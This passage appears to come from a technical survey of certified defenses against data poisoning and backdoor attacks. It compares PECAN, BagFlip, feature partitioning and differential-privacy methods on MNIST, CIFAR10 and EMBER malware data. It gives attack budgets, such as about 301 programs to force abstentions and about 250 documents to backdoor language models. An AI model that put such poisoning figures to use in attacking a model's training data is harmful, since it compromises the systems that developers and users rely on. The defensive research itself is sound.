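| PECAN, always answers | 25.47 | 74.53 | – | 89.15 | – |

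PECAN reduces the attack success rate from 67.16% to 2.19% by abstaining. It correctly identifies 29.46% of the triggered malware, slightly less than the undefended network does. On clean data its accuracy is only 42.44%, compared with 98.37% without a defense.

The high abstention rate follows from the formula. The 600 modifications count as 1,200 changes, so the certified votes for the winner must exceed all other votes and abstentions combined by at least 2,400. With 3,000 networks, at least 2,700 must cast certified votes for the same label, or the whole defense abstains.

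Changing the number of networks does not easily solve this. With fewer than 2,400 networks, PECAN could not certify any prediction against 1,200 changes, even if all the networks agreed. But adding networks leaves less data for each. With 3,000 networks, each learns from only about 200 of the 600,000 programs.

Larger triggers also make certification harder. Against a one-feature version of the attack, PECAN had a clean accuracy of 72.55% and cut the attack success rate from the undefended network's 15.75% to 3.82%. Against a two-feature version, it had a clean accuracy of 66.36% and cut the attack success rate from 44.26% to 3.38%.

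DPA's results show why certifying the votes matters. It accepted a wrong answer for 33.91% of the triggered malware, which means at least 2,700 networks classified each of those programs as harmless. At most 600 networks could have trained on a poisoned program, because each poisoned program goes into only one partition. Therefore, at least 2,100 networks trained without poisoned programs gave the wrong answer. XBA builds its trigger from influential features, so the trigger can cause errors in networks that weren't trained on it.

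The version that always answers has an attack success rate of 25.47%, compared with 2.19% for PECAN and 67.16% for the undefended network. Its clean accuracy is 89.15%. It offers no proof, but it may be more practical for a developer who needs an answer for every program.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five empirical defenses. In the September 2023 version of the paper, the best of these, Isolation Forest, lowered the attack success rate only from 66.37% for the undefended network to 36.33%. It removes unusual training examples, but it discarded 73,961 programs and caught 146 of the 600 poisoned ones. Another filter, MDR, removed 647 programs, none of them poisoned.

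### Splitting the features instead

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, instead used feature partition aggregation (FPA), which gives every network all the training examples but only some of their features. A changed feature can then affect only one network, even if the attacker changes it in every training example and in the test input. As in DPA, the certified radius is half the winner's lead, but it counts changed features instead of changed examples.

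This is well suited to defending against XBA, which changes the same three features everywhere. With eight networks, FPA had an attack success rate of 0.72% and correctly identified 34.28% of the triggered malware, both better than PECAN. It abstained on the other 65.00% because at least seven of the eight networks must agree to certify a prediction against three changed features.

Zhang and colleagues then used three different triggers of three features each. FPA now had to allow for nine changed features, and they increased the number of networks to 23, at least 21 of which had to agree. FPA's accuracy on the triggered malware fell to 13.07%, and it abstained on 86.65%. PECAN's accuracy was higher, at 36.74%, because its certificate allows the trigger to be in different places. Its attack success rate was 1.51%.

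FPA failed against BadNets, probably because BadNets changes the labels of poisoned images and every FPA network trains on all the labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd's main guarantee does not cover changed labels or inserted or deleted examples, although they discuss label changes in a supplement.

### When the defense does not answer

Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers may try to make PECAN abstain rather than give a wrong answer. The certificate guarantees only that the predicted label will stay the same, so poisoning can still reduce the radius until PECAN abstains. In the EMBER test, an attacker could force an abstention by changing the votes of just over 300 of the 3,000 networks, even if all of them would otherwise agree. That could take as few as 301 inserted programs, about 0.05% of the training set, if each went into a different partition.

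How much harm this does depends on what happens to the programs PECAN does not classify. If a malware scanner let them through, 70.54% of the triggered malware in the XBA test would get past it, which is more than with no defense. If the scanner blocked them or sent them to a human analyst, the attack would mostly fail, but more than half of the clean test set would also be blocked or need checking.

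## How the two defenses compare, and what later work adds

BagFlip and PECAN both certify predictions against attacks that combine poisoned training data with a trigger. PECAN's certificates cover inserted, deleted and altered examples, no matter how the attacker alters them. BagFlip's certificates cover only altered examples and depend on how many features the attacker changes in each.

PECAN can also handle more kinds of trigger. BagFlip limits the number of features a trigger can change, while PECAN works with any limit its evasion certification method supports. Zhang and colleagues tested it against triggers that can change every pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST (where pixels range from 0 to 1) and 2/255 on CIFAR10. Certified accuracy was similar to that under F1.

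BagFlip's certificates hold with 99.9% confidence for a number of predictions fixed in advance, while PECAN's are certain and its networks can be reused without such a limit. The limit may matter little in practice. If the defender plans for a million predictions instead of 10,000, the lower bound on p* for a unanimous vote of 1,000 networks on MNIST falls only from 0.982 to 0.977.

BagFlip has the advantage of working with any learning algorithm, so the defender can choose the most accurate network. PECAN requires networks whose predictions an evasion certification method can prove robust, which in practice means simple networks.

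### The direct comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared the two defenses under F1, using BagFlip bags of 100 examples for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR10 and 3,000 for EMBER. For each dataset, they tested one version of PECAN that trained each network on as many examples as a bag holds, and another with twice as many networks to compensate for counting each modification as two changes. On MNIST, they also tested PECAN-3000, which has 3,000 networks, because its normal accuracy matched BagFlip's.

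On CIFAR10 and EMBER, PECAN had much higher certified accuracy than BagFlip at every poisoning amount, and similar normal accuracy. Much of the gap comes from BagFlip's noise, which can change 20% of the features on MNIST. The researchers had to reduce this to 5% on CIFAR10 and EMBER to keep the networks accurate, and that is too little noise to hide a trigger well. However, PECAN's lead covers only tiny amounts of poison, at most 0.05% of the training set on CIFAR10 and 0.017% on EMBER.

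On MNIST, which defense does better depends on the networks BagFlip uses. In the September 2023 version of the paper, BagFlip used a convolutional network, which is suited to images, while PECAN used fully connected ones. PECAN-3000 had higher certified accuracy up to R = 0.63%, but from 0.98% to 1.63% only BagFlip certified anything. In the main comparison of the May 2024 revision, BagFlip also uses fully connected networks, and PECAN-3000 has higher certified accuracy throughout.

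Using the same networks for both defenses isolates the effect of their proofs. But a developer choosing between the defenses would give BagFlip the better network, so the 2023 comparison is more relevant to that choice. PECAN's results on MNIST and CIFAR10 may also be slightly too high because of the gap in its proof for three or more classes.

### PECAN's ceiling

PECAN's formula limits how much poisoning it can certify against. The radius r is largest when all n networks cast certified votes for the same label. N2 and N3 are then zero, so r = n/2. This covers at most n/4 modified examples because each modified example counts twice.

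| Dataset | Networks (n) | Training examples per network | Most modifications covered | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 100 | 150 | 0.25% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 300 | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 750 | 1.25% |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 1,000 | 12 | 0.024% |
| CIFAR10 | 100 | 500 | 25 | 0.05% |
| EMBER | 200 | 3,000 | 50 | 0.008% |
| EMBER | 400 | 1,500 | 100 | 0.017% |

If each network learns from k examples, the ceiling is 1/(4k) of the training set, so doubling the ceiling means halving each network's data. PECAN-3000's networks already learn from only about 20 images each, or about two per digit. Matching BagFlip's 1.63% would take at least 3,912 networks with about 15 images each.

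Actual results fall short of the ceiling because the networks are rarely unanimous. At R = 0.98%, or 588 modified images, the winning label's certified votes must exceed the runner-up's certified votes and all abstentions combined by at least 2,352. In the 2023 comparison, no correctly classified test image reached that margin with 3,000 networks.

For the same amount of data per network, Bagging's random sampling gives it a higher limit against trigger-less attacks, about 0.69/k compared with PECAN's 0.25/k. Most of the difference arises because PECAN counts a modified example twice, while Bagging treats it as a replacement for the original. The rest comes from chance. Some random bags contain several poisoned examples, which leaves more of the other bags clean, whereas PECAN's guarantee has to cover the case where the attacker puts every poisoned example in a different partition. Zhang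 and colleagues also attribute the remaining gap on MNIST mainly to the way the two defenses count changes.

They suggest replacing DPA with finite aggregation, an extension that gives higher certified accuracy. The gain may be limited, though. A 2022 conjecture by Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi implies that both methods are asymptotically optimal against trigger-less attacks, so other defenses could improve on them only by a constant factor.

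### Computing costs

On one graphics processor, PECAN took 5.0 hours to train 600 networks on MNIST, 5.9 hours for 1,200 and 10.5 hours for 3,000. Training took 0.6 hours on CIFAR10 and at most 1.3 hours on EMBER. BagFlip took about 16 hours to train 1,000 networks on MNIST. Preparing its table of radii took another 8 hours in this comparison, although the BagFlip paper reported two hours for an MNIST table. PECAN needs no table because it uses a simple formula to calculate its radius.

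However, PECAN must run evasion certification on every network for each new input, which is fast for small networks but slow for large ones. Zhang and colleagues tried a more precise method, αβ-CROWN, with 100 ResNets (deeper image networks) on TinyImageNet (a harder image collection). Certifying one input took 42 minutes, so 1,000 inputs would take 29 days. They suggest that networks could share intermediate results to save time, but they had not built this. BagFlip avoids the problem because it only needs each network's answer.

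### Extending BagFlip to other kinds of noise

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) keep BagFlip's random bags but allow Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise as well as random flips. Features no longer have to be restricted to a limited number of values. The defender can also limit the overall size of a change instead of the number of changed features. For example, an ℓ2 distance of 1 allows one pixel to go from black to white, or 100 pixels to change by 0.1 each.

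BagFlip's method of sorting outcomes by their probability ratio becomes very difficult with these kinds of noise. Rose and Oprea instead calculate how much the attacker can shift the probability of any outcome. The simplest measure of this is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a bag with s poisoned examples and Gaussian noise of strength σ, it is at most

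2Φ(√(sε² + ε_t²) / 2σ) − 1,

where ε is the largest ℓ2 change to a poisoned example, ε_t is the size of the trigger and Φ is the normal distribution function. The defender averages this over the possible values of s, weighted by their probability.

Suppose 1% of the training images are poisoned, each bag holds 100 images, σ is 0.5, ε is 1 and there is no trigger. The formula gives 0.68 for a bag with one poisoned image and 0.84 for a bag with two. The average over all bags is 0.48, so in a two-class problem a label with more than 98.2% of the votes is certain to keep its majority. Without noise, every bag with a poisoned image would have a value of 1, which would raise the average to 0.63 and make a certificate impossible. The actual method uses a family of more precise measures called hockey-stick divergences.

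On the digits 1 and 7, the method certified over 45% of test images against a backdoor attack with R = 2% and an ℓ2 limit of 1 for both the poisoned images and the trigger. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial beyond R = 0.5%, and BagFlip certified 4% at R = 1% in its own test on this dataset. An ℓ2 limit of 1 allows any one-pixel change, so the new certificate also covers F1 triggers. The comparison with BagFlip is not quite even because its test also allowed changed labels and used 1,000 networks instead of 10,000.

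The advantage over Bagging shrinks quickly as the changes get larger. Against trigger-less attacks on MNIST, the certified radius was much larger than Bagging's at an ℓ2 distance of 1, but almost the same at 2, which corresponds to four fully changed pixels. Gaussian noise usually worked best. For attacks limited by the sum of all pixel changes, Laplace noise was slightly better at R = 1.5% and above.

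Rose and Oprea also prove that their method gives exactly the same certificates as BagFlip when it uses BagFlip's noise. Their calculation is faster because its running time depends on the number of changed features instead of the total number of features. Their analysis suggests that BagFlip may be more robust than its certificates show, because BagFlip's proof allows for learning algorithms that can use information about which original example each noisy copy came from. The real networks are trained without this information.

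Rose and Oprea's method also handles changed labels more flexibly, because it gives labels their own noise. BagFlip treats a label as one more feature, so it can certify combined changes to features and labels only if both have the same number of possible values. The separate label noise helped only on two-class problems, where some certificates for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart covered changes to the features and labels of 3.5% of the training set. With more classes, plain Bagging did better.

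Like BagFlip, the method covers only altered training examples, not inserted or deleted ones, and needs thousands of networks. The experiments used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR10, and did not include PECAN.

### Certificates from differential privacy

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* builds on differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data that limits how much any one training record can affect the distribution of a program's outputs. The same limit restricts what a poisoned record can do. This paper, too, measures that effect with hockey-stick divergences, and it combines the effects of poison and a trigger in one certificate.

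One version trains networks with DP-SGD, a standard privacy method. Each training step limits how much any example can change the network and adds Gaussian noise to the combined update. The defender also adds noise to the test input to protect against triggers. This version covers inserted and deleted training examples, but the defender must train many networks to estimate the probability of each answer.

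Another version is closer to PECAN. It splits the data as DPA does but uses noise on the test input in place of evasion certification. If the attacker changes r of the n partitions, and a trigger alone can shift a probability by at most δ, the combined shift is at most

r/n + (1 − r/n)δ.

With 100 partitions, ten of them poisoned, and δ = 0.2, this gives 0.28. In a two-class problem, a label is therefore safe if it has more than 78% of the vote.

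This avoids PECAN's restriction to simple networks, since the defender only needs each network's predictions on noisy inputs. The experiments used ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on MNIST and CIFAR10. The certificates are again probabilistic, and splitting the data still limits them. With 100 partitions, no certificate can cover 50 or more poisoned partitions. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, and the certificates do not cover poison in that data. The experiments compared DP-SGD with DPA but not with BagFlip or PECAN, so they do not show whether it certifies more than those two defenses.

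### Analyzing the training process

Other researchers have also analyzed training itself, as Antidote did for decision trees. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates bounds on the network parameters that training could produce from any allowed version of the data. This lets a developer certify a single network instead of a large ensemble, but uncertainty can build up over many training steps and make the bounds too wide to be useful.

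*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids such loose bounds by treating certification as an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It presents the first general framework for unmodified training that is both sound, meaning it never certifies a vulnerable prediction, and complete, meaning it can certify every robust one. BagFlip and PECAN are sound (apart from the gap in PECAN's proof) but not complete, since their radii are only lower bounds. Completeness requires a lot of computation, however, because exact certification is NP-complete even for a single pass through a trained network.

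According to the paper, existing strategies, including splitting the data among several models, either fail against new attacks or do not apply to general training. PECAN's proof covers new attacks within the perturbation space, but PECAN cannot certify a single network trained in the usual way.

*RPP* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, for the detection of poisoned training examples, which a developer could then remove.

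### Counts, percentages and language models

A certified radius can be stated as a number of examples or as a percentage of the training set, and the difference matters for large datasets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues put backdoors into language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

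If that pattern holds, a percentage alone is of little use for judging whether a defense is strong enough. A certificate against 0.001% poisoning covers two documents in a training set of 250,000, far fewer than the attacker needs. In a set of 250 million, it covers 2,500 documents, ten times what the attacker needs.

The maximum number of poisoned examples PECAN can cover depends only on the number of networks. To cover 250 inserted documents, it would need at least 500 networks, each trained on about 0.2% of the data. Bagging could train each network on up to about 0.28% if the attacker replaced 250 documents. These percentages stay the same as the dataset grows, so each network would get more text and could become more accurate while the defense still covered the same number of poisoned documents.

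Even so, a developer would have to train hundreds of language models, each on a tiny part of the available text. Neither BagFlip nor PECAN has been shown to work at that scale. Their certificates also cover one predicted label, whereas a language model's answer consists of many successive predictions.
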